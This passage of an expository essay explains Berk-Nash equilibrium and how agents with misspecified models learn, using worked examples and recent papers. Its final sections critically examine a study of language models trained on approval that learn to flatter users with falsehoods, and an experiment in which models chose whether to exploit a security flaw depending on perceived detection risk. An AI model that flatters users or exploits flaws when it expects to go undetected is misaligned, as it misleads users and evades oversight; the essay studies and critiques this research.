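where the sum runs over the actions. An action that the agent never takes has zero weight, so K ignores whatever ν predicts about it. The closest models are now the ones that minimize K(σ, ν), and they can change when σ does. In the dealer's game, if the agent stakes in a share s of rounds, K is 0.184s for the 0.6 model and 0.192(1 − s) for the 0.3 model. The 0.6 model is closer when s is below about 0.511, and the 0.3 model is closer when s is above it.

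Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, turned this into a solution concept. A *Berk-Nash equilibrium* is a set of shares σ for which some belief w meets two conditions:

- Optimality: every action with σ(a) > 0 has the highest expected reward under the mixture with weights w.
- Belief restriction: w gives weight only to models that minimize K(σ, ν).

The dealer's game has one such equilibrium. The agent stakes in 51.1 per cent of rounds, which makes the two models equally close to the truth. It puts a weight of 5/6 on the 0.6 model, so the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.55 and the two actions look equally good. It earns about 0.42 a round, whereas always keeping would earn 0.55.

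With several players, each must meet both conditions, and the data each player sees depend on what everyone does. Replacing the condition on beliefs with a requirement that beliefs be correct gives the definition of Nash equilibrium.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has a Berk-Nash equilibrium, under mild conditions on the models. The parameter set must be compact, predictions must vary continuously with the parameters, and arbitrarily close to every model there must be models that give positive probability to everything that can happen. The usual proof for Nash equilibrium doesn't work here because it needs the set of best responses to be convex. That set may not be convex, since one admissible belief may justify staking and another keeping, while no single belief justifies mixing the two. Esponda and Pouzo solve this problem by adding small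 random shocks to the payoffs, finding a fixed point among beliefs instead of actions, and then letting the shocks shrink to zero.

### Why settled behaviour must be an equilibrium

A result about learning motivates this definition. Suppose an agent has finitely many actions and finitely many models, and always chooses the action that maximizes its expected reward in the current round. Suppose also that every model gives positive probability to every outcome that can occur. If the agent eventually repeats one action a* forever, then a* is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

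To prove it, imagine that for each action somebody has drawn an endless list of outcomes in advance. The kth time the agent takes action a, it sees the kth entry on a's list. This leaves all the probabilities as they were, but the law of large numbers now applies to each list separately, however the agent chooses its actions. If the shares of the actions converge to σ, the log odds on a model ν against a closest model ν*, divided by the number of rounds, therefore converge to

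Σ σ(a) · E ln [ν(x | a) / ν*(x | a)] = K(σ, ν*) − K(σ, ν)

This is negative unless ν is also a closest model. The weight on every model that is not closest goes to zero, as in Berk's theorem, but with the action-weighted divergence in place of the ordinary one.

If the agent ends up repeating a*, then σ puts all its weight on a*. The agent's beliefs are lists of weights between 0 and 1, so some subsequence of them converges to a limit w*. This limit gives weight only to the models closest under a*, as the belief restriction requires. In every late round the agent chose a*, so no other action had a higher expected reward under its belief at the time. Expected reward is a weighted average over the models and varies continuously with the weights, so no other action has a higher expected reward under w* either. This satisfies the optimality condition and completes the proof.

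Esponda and Pouzo also prove this for a continuum of actions and models. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will settle on an equilibrium, or determine which one if there are several.

An agent can keep switching between actions without its beliefs converging. In the dealer's game, the agent stakes when its odds on 0.6 are above 5 to 1 and keeps when they are below. Staking tends to lower the odds and keeping tends to raise them, so they hover around 5 to 1 without converging, but the share of its actions that are stakes converges to 0.511. Because the agent takes its two actions under different beliefs, Esponda and Pouzo define a *generalized* Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each action in use may have its own supporting belief. They show that whenever the shares of a short-sighted agent's actions converge, the limit is one of these equilibria. A single belief can support all the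 actions in use under *weak identification*, which means that all the closest models agree about the results of those actions.

Under weak identification, the theorem also covers agents that plan ahead. In the limit, the agent learns nothing from its usual actions. It might learn something from a different action, and information can't have negative expected value to an agent that faces the same problem afresh each round. So if the agent counts this benefit and still declines to try the other action, that action can't have a higher expected immediate reward.

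### A worker whose model fits perfectly

A worker who exerts effort a produces output equal to (ability + a) × θ, plus normal noise with variance 1, where θ is the return. Effort lowers the worker's payoff by a²/2. The worker's ability and the true return are both 1, but the worker is certain that its ability is 2 and tries to learn only θ.

At effort a, output averages 1 + a, while the model with return θ puts the average at (2 + a)θ. For normal distributions with the same variance of 1, the KL divergence is half the squared difference between the means:

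K = ½ [(2 + a)θ − (1 + a)]²

This is zero when θ = (1 + a)/(2 + a), which is always below 1. The worker blames its disappointing output on a poor return because it won't consider that its ability might be lower. Given θ, it chooses a to maximize (2 + a)θ − a²/2, so a = θ. Substituting a for θ in the first condition gives a(2 + a) = 1 + a, or a² + a − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is a = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

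The best effort is 1, with an expected payoff of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The worker's effort of 0.618 has an expected payoff of 1.618 − 0.191 = 1.427, about 0.073 less per round.

The worker's model fits its data perfectly. At an effort of 0.618, output averages 1.618, and the model predicts 2.618 × 0.618, which is also 1.618. The noise is right as well, so the predicted and true distributions are identical and the on-path divergence is zero. No statistical test on data from this effort level could detect the model's error, which is in the slope. The worker believes that an extra unit of effort adds 0.618 to output, when it adds 1, so it expects a payoff of only 1.354 from the effort that is actually best.

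Suppose the worker starts with the correct belief that the return is 1. It chooses the best effort and expects an output of 3, but output averages 2. After enough rounds it concludes that the return is 2/3 and cuts its effort. At that effort it estimates a return of 0.625, so it cuts its effort again and estimates 0.619. The estimates continue down to 0.618, with a slightly lower payoff each time. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), whose model includes this example as a special case, found that overconfidence can make learning self-defeating in this way. Esponda and Pouzo show that for any smooth, strictly convex cost that starts flat and grows steep enough, the overconfident worker does too little, and that the shortfall vanishes as its believed ability approaches the true one.

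A wrong model can also be harmless if it gets the slope right where the agent ends up. Esponda and Pouzo compare two taxpayers who don't understand that their tax is progressive. Suppose effort x brings an income z of x plus normal noise, the tax is z²/10, and effort costs x²/10. The best effort is 2.5. One taxpayer assumes that the tax is a fixed fraction of income. It learns the average rate, x/10, mistakes this for the rate on its next unit of income, and works too hard, at 3.33. Leaving out a constant for the noise, its payoff is 1.11 instead of 1.25. The other taxpayer is just as wrong about the shape of the tax, assuming that it rises in a straight line from an unknown starting point. But the slope that best fits its data is x/5, which is exactly the true expected marginal rate, so it chooses 2.5 and loses nothing.

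### A monopolist that cannot keep to one price

In an example that goes back to Nyarko (1991), no single action is an equilibrium. A monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Sales average 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so revenue averages 68 or 20, and the monopolist should always charge 2. But it doesn't know these averages. It assumes that sales at price p average α − βp, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. It also assumes, correctly, that the noise is normal with variance 1. The line through the two true averages is 42 − 4p, and both coefficients lie outside the monopolist's ranges.

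If the monopolist always charges 2, the only model that predicts sales of 34 is α = 40, β = 3. This model predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for a revenue of 100. That is more than the 68 the monopolist earns at the low price, so it wants to switch. If it always charges 10, the models that predict sales of 2 have β between 3.1 and 3.5. They predict revenue between 53.6 and 60 at the low price, well above the 20 it earns at the high price, so the monopolist wants to switch back.

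So any equilibrium must use both prices, which requires them to look equally good: 2(α − 2β) = 10(α − 10β), or α = 12β. If the monopolist charges 10 in a share σ of periods, the action-weighted divergence is

K = ½(1 − σ)(34 − α + 2β)² + ½σ(2 − α + 10β)²

For small σ the minimum is at the edge of the class, where α = 40. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero then gives

β = (3 + 92σ) / (1 + 24σ)

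The prices look equally good when β = 40/12 = 10/3, which happens at σ = 1/36. For any larger σ, the closest model favours the low price, so Esponda and Pouzo conclude that σ = 1/36 is the only equilibrium.

In this equilibrium the monopolist expects a revenue of 66.7 from either price, but it gets 68 from the low price and 20 from the high one. It charges the high price once every 36 periods on average and loses 48 each time, or about 1.33 a period. Its model misfits the data the monopolist observes, with an on-path divergence of 0.52 nats a period, most of it from the rare periods at the high price. Yet the monopolist loses only 2 per cent of the best revenue, while the worker, whose divergence is zero, loses nearly 5 per cent of the best payoff.

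The monopolist chooses its price based on its current estimate of β, not at random. During a long run at the low price, the estimate drifts down towards 3 until the high price looks worth charging. The monopolist then sells about 2 units instead of the 7 or so it expected, and its estimate goes back up. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study such cases by tracking how often the agent has taken each action. In the long run, these frequencies determine what the agent can believe. They found that in some of Nyarko's examples the frequencies converge even though the action never does. The 1/36 is best read as one of these long-run frequencies.

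### Self-confirming equilibrium

If the coin agent sees the coin only when it stakes, and always keeps because it believes the bias is 0.3, it is in a self-confirming equilibrium. Its actions are optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs are wrong only about staking, which it never does. If the true bias is 0.6, it earns on average 0.05 less per round than it would by staking.

When the model class contains the truth, Berk-Nash equilibrium reduces to self-confirming equilibrium. The true model has K = 0 whatever the agent does, so every closest model must also have K = 0, which means it matches the truth after every action the agent uses. The belief restriction therefore only requires correct beliefs about the consequences of those actions. If the data also determine what the other actions would lead to, the agent's beliefs are correct for every action, and Esponda and Pouzo show that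 the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. For a single agent, this means that it acts optimally.

The overconfident worker also has correct on-path beliefs, so one couldn't tell its situation from a self-confirming one by its behaviour and data alone. The difference appears when the worker experiments. If it tries efforts of 0 and 2 equally often, its closest model has a return of 0.7 and predicts average outputs of 1.4 and 2.8, but the true averages are 1 and 3. No schedule of efforts would lead it to a return of 1.

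Even plenty of data about every action is not always enough. Esponda and Pouzo formalize a story from Tversky and Kahneman (1973) about an instructor who sees a student perform, praises or criticizes the student, and then sees a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the comment has no effect. The instructor wants a good second performance but incurs a penalty for dishonesty, meaning praise for a below-average performance or criticism of an above-average one. The instructor would do best to be honest, but assumes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of the comment plus noise, which leaves out regression to the mean.

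Students' second performances tend to be closer to the average, so those the instructor criticized for doing badly tend to improve, and those it praised for doing well tend to decline. Suppose a dishonest comment carries a penalty of twice the first performance's distance from the average. In equilibrium, the instructor attributes an improvement of 0.33 to criticism and a decline of 1.43 to praise. It criticizes everyone who scores below 0.88, or about 81 per cent of students, and loses 0.26 per student on average. It uses both comments regularly, so it has plenty of data about each. If it chose its comments at random, it would estimate both effects at zero and return to honest comments, but it has no reason to think that random comments would teach it anything different.

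| Agent | Class contains the truth? | On-path divergence (nats) | Best average reward | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin agent that sees the coin only when it stakes | Yes | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Overconfident worker | No | 0 | 1.5 | 0.073 |
| Monopolist | No | 0.52 | 68 | 1.33 |
| Instructor | No | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |

### When actions change the state

In these examples every round starts afresh. In a *Markov decision process* the environment also has a state, such as the agent's savings, and the probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and the agent's action. Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, extend Berk-Nash equilibrium to this setting. The equilibrium is now a distribution m over pairs of states and actions, and m(s, a) takes the place of σ(a) as the weight in the divergence. Optimality now refers to discounted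 future reward, calculated with the agent's equilibrium belief held fixed. There is also a third condition, *stationarity*, which requires the time spent in each state to reproduce itself under the true transition probabilities:

m(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s, a)

One of their examples is an agent that doesn't realize that its performance today depends on its performance yesterday. Suppose that with effort x the true chance of success is x/2, plus 1/4 if the agent succeeded last time. The agent's reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus x²/2 for the effort. It believes that the chance of success is θx whatever happened last time. At a constant effort, the long-run success rate p must satisfy p = x/2 + p/4, so p = 2x/3. The agent's closest model matches this rate, which gives θ = 2/3, and the agent therefore chooses x = 2/3. If it cares only about the current round, this is too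 much effort, since the best choice is 1/2. If it cares about its long-run average reward, 2/3 is the best choice, because each success also makes later ones more likely. The agent doesn't know about this effect, but it happens to choose correctly because it attributes the whole success rate to its effort.

More often the mistake hurts the agent. In an earlier draft, *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015), Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who doesn't realize that layoffs are more common when jobs are hard to find. Because the worker mostly looks for jobs in bad times, they become too pessimistic about finding one and accept wages that are too low. In another example, an investor overlooks a positive correlation between shocks to productivity and shocks to their utility. They invest more when productivity is low, underestimate productivity as a result, and end up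 investing too little.

The link between learning and equilibrium is weaker here. The argument for agents that plan ahead relied on information never having negative expected value, which can fail when the state changes. Suppose an untried action leads to room A if hypothesis 1 is true and to room B if hypothesis 2 is true. A prize of 1 is in room A only under hypothesis 2, and in room B only under hypothesis 1, so the action never wins the prize. But an agent that gives each hypothesis a weight of one half, and holds that belief fixed, values the action at 1/2 because it expects an even chance of the prize in whichever room it reaches. An agent that expects to learn from where it lands values the action at zero. The learning agent therefore always takes a safe 0.25 instead, although the gamble would look better to it if it held its belief fixed.

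An analyst who models such an agent with a fixed belief may therefore predict the wrong behaviour, even when the class contains the truth. Esponda and Pouzo prove that steady states of learning are equilibria if any one of three conditions holds: the agent believes that the current state doesn't affect the next one, the data determine the agent's predictions for every state and action, or the agent visits every state with positive probability in the steady state. They say that applications typically meet at least one.

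Their existence theorem covers only finitely many states and actions, which excludes models with normal distributions, including some of their own examples. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2022) extends the theorem to infinite spaces. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (Ghosh, 2025) considers changes that make the agent choose higher actions at any given belief, and gives conditions under which they also raise the lowest and highest models the agent can end up believing in. It also derives an upper bound on how much steady-state welfare the agent loses by having a misspecified class.

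### Computing the equilibria

The monopolist's equilibrium takes a few lines of algebra, but larger problems need an algorithm. Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, build one from linear programs. For a given model, a linear program finds the best policy by choosing how often the agent expects to visit each pair of state and action. Other linear equations describe how often it actually visits them, and the divergence of each model is linear in these true frequencies. With a finite class, an equilibrium consists of a model, its best policy and the true frequencies under that policy, such that no other model in the class has a lower divergence. (The conditions as printed require the expected visits to be possible under the model but not to be the best ones, though the proof relies on this.)

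This formulation requires a single model rather than a belief spread over several, so it may have no solution when the class is finite. In the dealer's game, an agent certain of 0.6 stakes, which makes 0.3 the closest model, but an agent certain of 0.3 acts in a way that makes 0.6 the closest again. Zhu and Han's existence theorem avoids this problem by assuming a convex parameter set, and a set of two coins is not convex.

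The paper also states, without proof, that minimizing the divergence over all pairs of a model and a policy optimal for it yields an equilibrium. The monopolist is a counterexample. The minimum pairs the model α = 40, β = 10/3 with always charging 2, which is optimal because both prices are equally good under that model. The divergence is 0.22 nats, lower than the equilibrium's 0.52. But a monopolist that always charged 2 would come to believe that β = 3, which fits its data perfectly, and would then raise its price. The minimization fails because it evaluates each model on data from that model's own policy, whereas the belief restriction compares all models on data from the same policy.

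Zhu and Han then smooth the agent's choices, so that it takes better actions with higher probability instead of always taking the best one. Behaviour then changes continuously with belief, without the sudden switches that make equilibria hard to find. Their learning algorithm treats each model as an option in a bandit problem. It picks a model, follows its smoothed policy, estimates its divergence, and picks models with low divergence more often. By the end of a 1,500-round test with three states, two actions and four models, it was choosing the closest model in about 82 per cent of rounds.

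But the algorithm minimizes the same kind of quantity as the failed characterization, so it can settle on a model that isn't the closest one for the data it produces. The test couldn't have revealed this, because the least noisy of its four models is the closest whatever the agent does. The models are the true environment mixed with 5, 15, 30 or 45 per cent uniform noise, and more noise moves a model farther from the truth in every state and after every action.

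## Does a misspecified agent settle on one way of acting?

An agent may never settle on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and if there are several, which one it reaches may depend on chance. Suppose the dealer reverses its rule and tosses a coin with a bias of 0.6 whenever the agent stakes and one with a bias of 0.3 whenever it keeps its 0.55. The agent's two hypotheses stay the same. An agent that always stakes becomes certain that the bias is 0.6 and goes on staking, while one that always keeps becomes certain that the bias is 0.3 and goes on keeping. Both actions are equilibria, but staking earns 0.05 more per round on average.

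An agent that starts with even odds on 0.6 keeps at first, so it sees tosses of the 0.3 coin. Each toss doubles the odds with probability 0.3 and multiplies them by 4/7 with probability 0.7. The expected odds after a toss equal the odds before it, since 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 1. A positive quantity with this property is called a *martingale*, and it has at most a one-in-five chance of ever reaching five times its starting value. The agent stakes only when the odds exceed 5 to 1, so it has at least an 80 per cent chance of never staking.

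The agent may still get lucky and see three heads at the start. This happens with probability 0.027 and takes the odds to 8 to 1. The agent then stakes and sees tosses of the 0.6 coin, and the same argument applied to the inverse odds shows that it has at least a 3/8 chance of staking for ever.

### Equilibria that attract nearby beliefs

Each action in the reversed game is a *uniformly strict* equilibrium, meaning that it is the only optimal action under every belief supported on the models closest to the data it generates. Esponda and Pouzo present a theorem by Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) that, with finitely many actions and outcomes, the uniformly strict equilibria are exactly the *uniformly stable* actions. An action is uniformly stable if the agent ends up repeating it with probability as close to one as we like, provided the agent starts with enough weight on models whose predictions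 for that action are close enough to those of the closest models. This must hold for every optimal policy, whether or not the agent is patient.

Strictness leads to stability because the same action is best, by at least some fixed margin, under all beliefs near the closest models. More information is worth very little to an agent with such beliefs, so even a patient agent takes that action, and the resulting data usually keep its beliefs near those models.

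This can fail without strictness. Suppose the true bias is 0.6 and the agent sees the coin only when it stakes. Keeping is then a self-confirming equilibrium. But keeping produces no data, so the 0.6 model fits as well as any other, and an agent certain of 0.6 stakes for ever.

Stability concerns agents whose beliefs start near an equilibrium. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack also prove that an agent that starts elsewhere has a positive probability of ending up at any given uniformly strict equilibrium, provided that its prior covers the whole class and it believes its actions don't affect the outcomes, as the dealer's victim does. Some possible run of outcomes always looks like the data from that equilibrium, and once such a run has moved the agent's belief close enough, the agent's own actions keep it there.

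### Tracking how often the agent takes each action

For agents that never settle on one action, as in the original dealer's game, Esponda and colleagues follow σₜ, the share of each action in the first t rounds. The next action changes the shares by a small step:

σₜ₊₁ = σₜ + (eₜ₊₁ − σₜ) / (t + 1)

Here eₜ₊₁ puts all its weight on the action taken in round t + 1. After many rounds, σₜ approximately determines what the agent can believe, and so which actions can come next. In continuous time this gives

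dσ/dτ ∈ ΔF(ΔΘ(σ)) − σ

Θ(σ) is the set of closest models, and ΔΘ(σ) is the set of all beliefs over them. F gives the actions that are optimal under at least one of those beliefs, and the outer Δ allows any mixture of those actions. The clock τ advances by 1/t in round t, so it grows roughly like the logarithm of t. The formula is a *differential inclusion* instead of an equation because an indifferent agent can move in more than one direction.

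The theorem is that, with probability one, the actual shares eventually stay as close as we like to some solution of the inclusion over any fixed stretch of τ. If all solutions approach a single equilibrium uniformly from every starting point, the shares converge to it. In the original dealer's game, every solution moves towards a share of 0.511. An agent that had staked for the first 100 rounds would then keep until about round 196 to reach that share. For the monopolist, Esponda and Pouzo show in the same way that the share of high prices converges to 1/36. If it had charged the high price for the first 100 periods, it would need until about period 3,600 to bring the share down to 1/36.

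The inclusion is less useful for ruling limits out. The reversed game has a third equilibrium, in which the agent stakes in 48.9 per cent of rounds and is indifferent about staking. Deviations from this equilibrium tend to grow, so we wouldn't expect an agent to end up there, but the inclusion still permits a solution that stays there. Murooka and Yamamoto (2025) give separate conditions under which learning has zero probability of converging to such a point.

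When a short-sighted agent has only two actions, its shares converge to a Berk-Nash equilibrium with probability one, provided that the models' divergences avoid certain exact ties. Li and Oikonomou (2024) prove this in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, and also construct an example with three actions in which the shares never converge. In problems with three or more actions, even finding an approximate equilibrium can take longer than any polynomial in the size of the problem, if a standard conjecture about computational hardness holds. Li and Oikonomou infer that no simple learning process is likely to reach an equilibrium quickly in every such problem.

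### When the closest models tie in the limit

A third method follows beliefs instead of actions. The standard martingale theorem for Bayesian beliefs is no help here, because it requires the data to come from the agent's own mixture. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) found a substitute, which Esponda and Pouzo explain. Take two models ν and ν′ and a number q > 0, and suppose that for every action the agent would choose when nearly certain of ν,

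E [ (ν′(x | a) / ν(x | a))^q ] ≤ 1

with the expectation under the true distribution. Then the q-th power of the odds on ν′ against ν never rises on average. If ν has this advantage over every other model, an agent that starts nearly certain of ν will probably become fully certain of it. The bound of one in five in the reversed game came from the same argument with q = 1.

This test can succeed where comparing KL divergences at the limit fails. Suppose an agent's ability is 0.4, but the agent thinks it could be either 0.4 or 0.6 and wants to learn which. Its chance of success is ability times effort plus a base rate of 0.2, which it wrongly believes is 0.19. It makes some effort whenever it is unsure of its ability, because effort is informative, and no effort when it is certain. At zero effort, both models predict a success rate of 0.19, so their KL divergences from the truth are equal,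 and certainty of either is an equilibrium.

At a small effort of 0.01, the true success rate is 0.204. The model with ability 0.4 predicts 0.194, and the false model, with ability 0.6, predicts 0.196. The false model fits better because the agent attributes some of its unexpected successes to high ability. Near-certainty that ability is 0.4 is therefore unstable, while near-certainty that it is 0.6 is stable. A smaller error in the base rate would only shrink the range of efforts at which this happens. In a version with more levels of ability, Frick, Iijima and Ishii show that belief converges to the highest level in the class, whatever the true level is.

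### Eliminating actions without proving convergence

We can also narrow down which actions an agent might keep taking without knowing whether its behaviour converges. In 2025, Esponda and Pouzo introduced a procedure that starts with all actions and eliminates them in rounds. Each round keeps only the actions that are optimal under some belief over the models closest to the data from some mixture of the remaining actions, and the procedure stops when a round eliminates nothing. They call the surviving actions *Berk-Nash rationalizable* and prove that, with probability one, every action the agent takes infinitely often is among them.

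For the overconfident worker, the procedure leaves a single action. Suppose effort can be anything from 0 to 1. Whatever mixture of efforts the worker uses, its closest model has a return between 1/2 and 2/3, so its effort must eventually lie in that range too. Efforts in that range produce return estimates between 0.6 and 0.625, and efforts in that narrower range produce estimates between 0.615 and 0.619. Repeating this step eliminates every effort except 0.618, so the worker's effort converges to 0.618 with probability one. In the dealer's games, the procedure eliminates no actions, because each action is optimal under one of the two models and either model can be the closest.

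### Patient agents that never stop experimenting

Patience can prevent an agent from settling on one way of acting. Suppose an agent can either keep 0.6 each round or bet on a coin toss, with a payoff of 1 if it guesses correctly. It sees the coin only when it bets, and it thinks the probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. An agent that cares only about the current round values a bet on either side at 0.5, so it keeps the 0.6 and learns nothing.

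A patient agent expects to find out which coin it faces and then win 70 per cent of its bets. With a discount factor of 0.9, always betting on the likelier side has an expected discounted average of about 0.63, so it bets. But this dealer tosses the 0.3 coin when the agent bets on heads and the 0.7 coin when it bets on tails. The tosses tend to count against the current bet, so the agent keeps changing sides. Betting still looks worthwhile at every belief it can reach, because it assumes there is only one coin and expects a few more tosses to identify it. It wins 30 per cent of its bets for ever, and earns half of what the short-sighted agent does.

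Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) proved, in a continuous-time model, that a misspecified agent may never settle on one way of acting. Esponda and Pouzo attribute this to the agent continually seeing a benefit in experimenting. Its experiments keep restoring the uncertainty that makes them seem worthwhile, whereas experiments tend to reduce that uncertainty when one of the agent's hypotheses is true.

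### Chance and the choice among equilibria

Many practical learning algorithms use randomness to explore. *Thompson sampling* draws one model at random from the current posterior and takes the action that is best under that model. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, in its version of July 2026, classifies what this does when there are two actions with normally distributed rewards and two models that recommend different actions:

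- If each model fits better on data from the action it recommends, belief converges to one of the two models, and chance decides which.
- If one model fits better whichever action the agent takes, belief converges to that model.
- If each model fits worse on data from the action it recommends, belief never converges, though its probability distribution does.

In the first case, each model has a well-defined probability of winning, which depends on the prior and on how strongly each action's data favour one model. We can compute this probability in the dealer's reversed game, which has two models. If the agent gives the 0.6 model a weight of p, it stakes with probability p, so the next toss is heads with probability 0.6p + 0.3(1 − p). The agent's mixture predicts the same probability, so p is also a martingale under the true process. Since p must end at 0 or 1, the probability that it ends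 at 1 is its starting value. Starting from even odds, Thompson sampling therefore has a 50 per cent chance of settling on staking, the better action, compared with at most 20 per cent for the agent that always takes the best-looking action.

The original dealer's game is an example of the third case. The log odds on the two models have no drift in the long run, so the agent stakes in 51.1 per cent of rounds on average, as in the equilibrium. But its belief keeps fluctuating instead of settling at the equilibrium's 5/6. In this case regret grows in proportion to time. Regret also grows in proportion to time in the first case if belief converges to the model that recommends the worse action. For larger classes of models, the paper gives sufficient conditions for belief to keep fluctuating among all of them. Under a symmetry assumption, these conditions become harder to meet as the class grows,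 so belief should usually end up on one model or a few.

In a continuum of models, even Berk's theorem can leave a choice open, because many parameters may fit the data equally well. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that belief still selects among them. In one of Jin's examples, an agent sees two results that both average zero. Its model has an ability q and circumstances c, both between 0 and 1, and predicts averages of q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a known constant. The divergence is

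K = ½ q² [(c − d)² + (q − c)²]

This is zero if q = 0, whatever c is, and also at the single point q = c = d. The agent can explain its poor results by having no ability, or by having some ability that its circumstances exactly cancel. After t observations, the parameters that the data have not yet ruled out form a strip along q = 0, with a width proportional to 1/√t, and a disc around the single point, with an area proportional to 1/t. Under a smooth prior, the weight on the disc relative to the strip shrinks like 1/√t, so the agent ends up believing that it has no ability. The exponents of 1/t, ½ for the strip and 1 for the disc, are the *local learning coefficients* of the two explanations, and belief concentrates where the coefficient is smallest. An explanation has a lower coefficient if it needs fewer coincidences, or if those coincidences can be less exact.

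Jin defines a *singular equilibrium* as an action that is optimal in the current round under a belief limited to these favoured parameters. Jin proves that any action an agent repeats for ever must be a singular equilibrium, assuming that all the closest parameters make the same predictions about the action's results. This result rules out some equilibria that rest on far-fetched beliefs about untried actions. If no singular equilibrium exists, the agent keeps changing its action. This can happen even when the class contains the truth, but only for a set of true parameters with prior probability zero.

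### Flattery, honesty and a single parameter

*Epistemic Traps* applies rationalizability to language models that developers train on human approval. In its main model, an agent can flatter a user by agreeing with a false belief or can honestly correct the user. The agent assumes that flattery earns approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so a single parameter has to describe both. If the true approval rates are p_S for flattery and p_H for honesty, and the agent flatters in a share s of rounds, the closest model has

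θ = s · p_S + (1 − s)(1 − p_H)

The agent flatters when θ, its estimate of flattery's approval rate, is above ½. If the true approval rates are 0.6 for flattery and 0.8 for honesty, and the agent flatters in a share s of rounds, then θ = 0.2 + 0.4s. An agent that always flatters reaches θ = 0.6 and keeps flattering, while one that is always honest reaches θ = 0.2 and stays honest. The agent keeps flattering once flattery's share exceeds 0.75, although flattery earns 0.2 less approval per round. This happens because the agent sees flattery work 60 per cent of the time and infers that honesty would work only 40 per cent of the time.

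If flattery is approved at a rate of 0.3 and honesty at 0.4, then θ = 0.6 − 0.3s, where s is the share of flattery. Constant flattery leads to θ = 0.3, at which the agent prefers honesty, and constant honesty leads to θ = 0.6, at which it prefers flattery. Neither action is an equilibrium, and *Epistemic Traps* describes the result as a cycle. There is still a mixed equilibrium at s = 1/3, where the agent is indifferent, and under the differential inclusion s moves towards this value from either side. The agent keeps switching between flattery and honesty, but its long-run approval rate settles at 0.367, compared with 0.4 for constant honesty.

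Honesty is the only rationalizable action when p_H is above ½ and p_S is below ½. *Epistemic Traps* compares this with the behavior of an agent that knows the true rates and is honest whenever p_H exceeds p_S. The paper also applies the model to hallucination, replacing flattery with a fluent falsehood, but the mathematics is identical, so this is not additional evidence for the idea.

### What the experiments on language models measured

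The experiments used six models from four developers: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the flattery experiment, a simulated user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose between AGREE and CORRECT. A neutral prompt instructed it to maximize a satisfaction score of 0 or 1 and to check the history to see what earned reward. The experimenters set the two approval rates on a 10 × 10 grid and ran 50 rounds with each of 10 random seeds at every point. At each round, the model saw only the previous ten. The experimenters measured how often the model flattered the user and how often it switched between the two answers over the final ten rounds.

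Flattery was rare in all six models when it had a low approval rate and honesty had a high one, and nearly universal in the reverse case. When both rates were high or both were low, the results varied widely. Switching was most frequent when both were low. *Epistemic Traps* takes the variation as evidence of several equilibria or of cycles, and concludes that a model of agents with correct beliefs cannot explain the data.

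The variation doesn't establish this, because the figures pool many pairs of approval rates. When both rates are high, flattery earns more approval in some pairs and honesty in others. An agent that knew the true rates would always flatter in the pairs where flattery earns more and never in the others, which would also produce a wide spread.

The short memory causes a larger problem. Consider an agent that estimates the two approval rates separately, with a uniform prior on each, so that its class contains the truth. It takes the action with the higher estimate and remembers ten rounds. If it flattered in all ten, it has no data on honesty and estimates its approval rate at ½. It switches to honesty if fewer than five of the ten earned approval, which is also when the one-parameter agent switches, given a uniform prior on θ. The two agents then behave alike in all four regions:

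| Approval of flattery and honesty | One parameter, full memory | Two parameters, ten-round memory | True rates known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.8 | honest | mostly honest | honest |
| 0.8 and 0.3 | flatters | mostly flatters | flatters |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | stays with either | tends to stay with either for a time | honest |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | alternates | alternates | honest |

So missing data and forgetting could produce the same pattern without misspecification. The agents differ in their predictions about an action they haven't tried. After nine of ten flattering answers earn approval, the one-parameter agent expects honesty to earn approval about one time in six, while the other still expects one in two. Asking the models for such predictions would distinguish the explanations, but the experimenters recorded only actions. They also didn't train the models. They treated a model's use of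 its recent history as Bayesian updating, whereas the flattery that worries developers arises when training changes the model's weights.

In the second experiment, which was about deception, a model could report a security flaw for 10 points or exploit it. Exploiting it earned 100 points if undetected and lost 100 if detected, so it had the higher expected score only if the risk of detection was below 0.45. In the theory, the agent considers only risks within some interval, and repeated exploitation moves its belief to the point in that interval nearest the true risk. The agent always exploits the flaw if the whole interval is below 0.45 and always reports it if the whole interval is above.

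The experimenters created such agents by writing the beliefs into the prompts. They told one version that the risk was less than 10 per cent and that it should "rarely update this belief, even after failures". It exploited nearly 100 per cent of the time, even when detection was certain. A version told that the risk was more than 90 per cent almost never exploited, even when there was no risk. These results show that the models followed instructions about what to believe, not that a language model has such limits of its own or acquires them in training.

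A third version was to estimate the risk from experience but keep its estimate between 0.1 and 0.6. It exploited at intermediate rates, which fell as the risk rose but often stayed above zero when the risk was above 0.45. *Epistemic Traps* counts this as a confirmation, since both actions are rationalizable in this case. But rationalizability only rules actions out, and here it rules out neither, so any rate of exploitation is compatible with it. If the true risk was above 0.45, a short-sighted Bayesian with full memory would learn that the risk was too high, switch from exploiting to reporting, and get no further data to change its mind.

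### Does the model make flattery inevitable?

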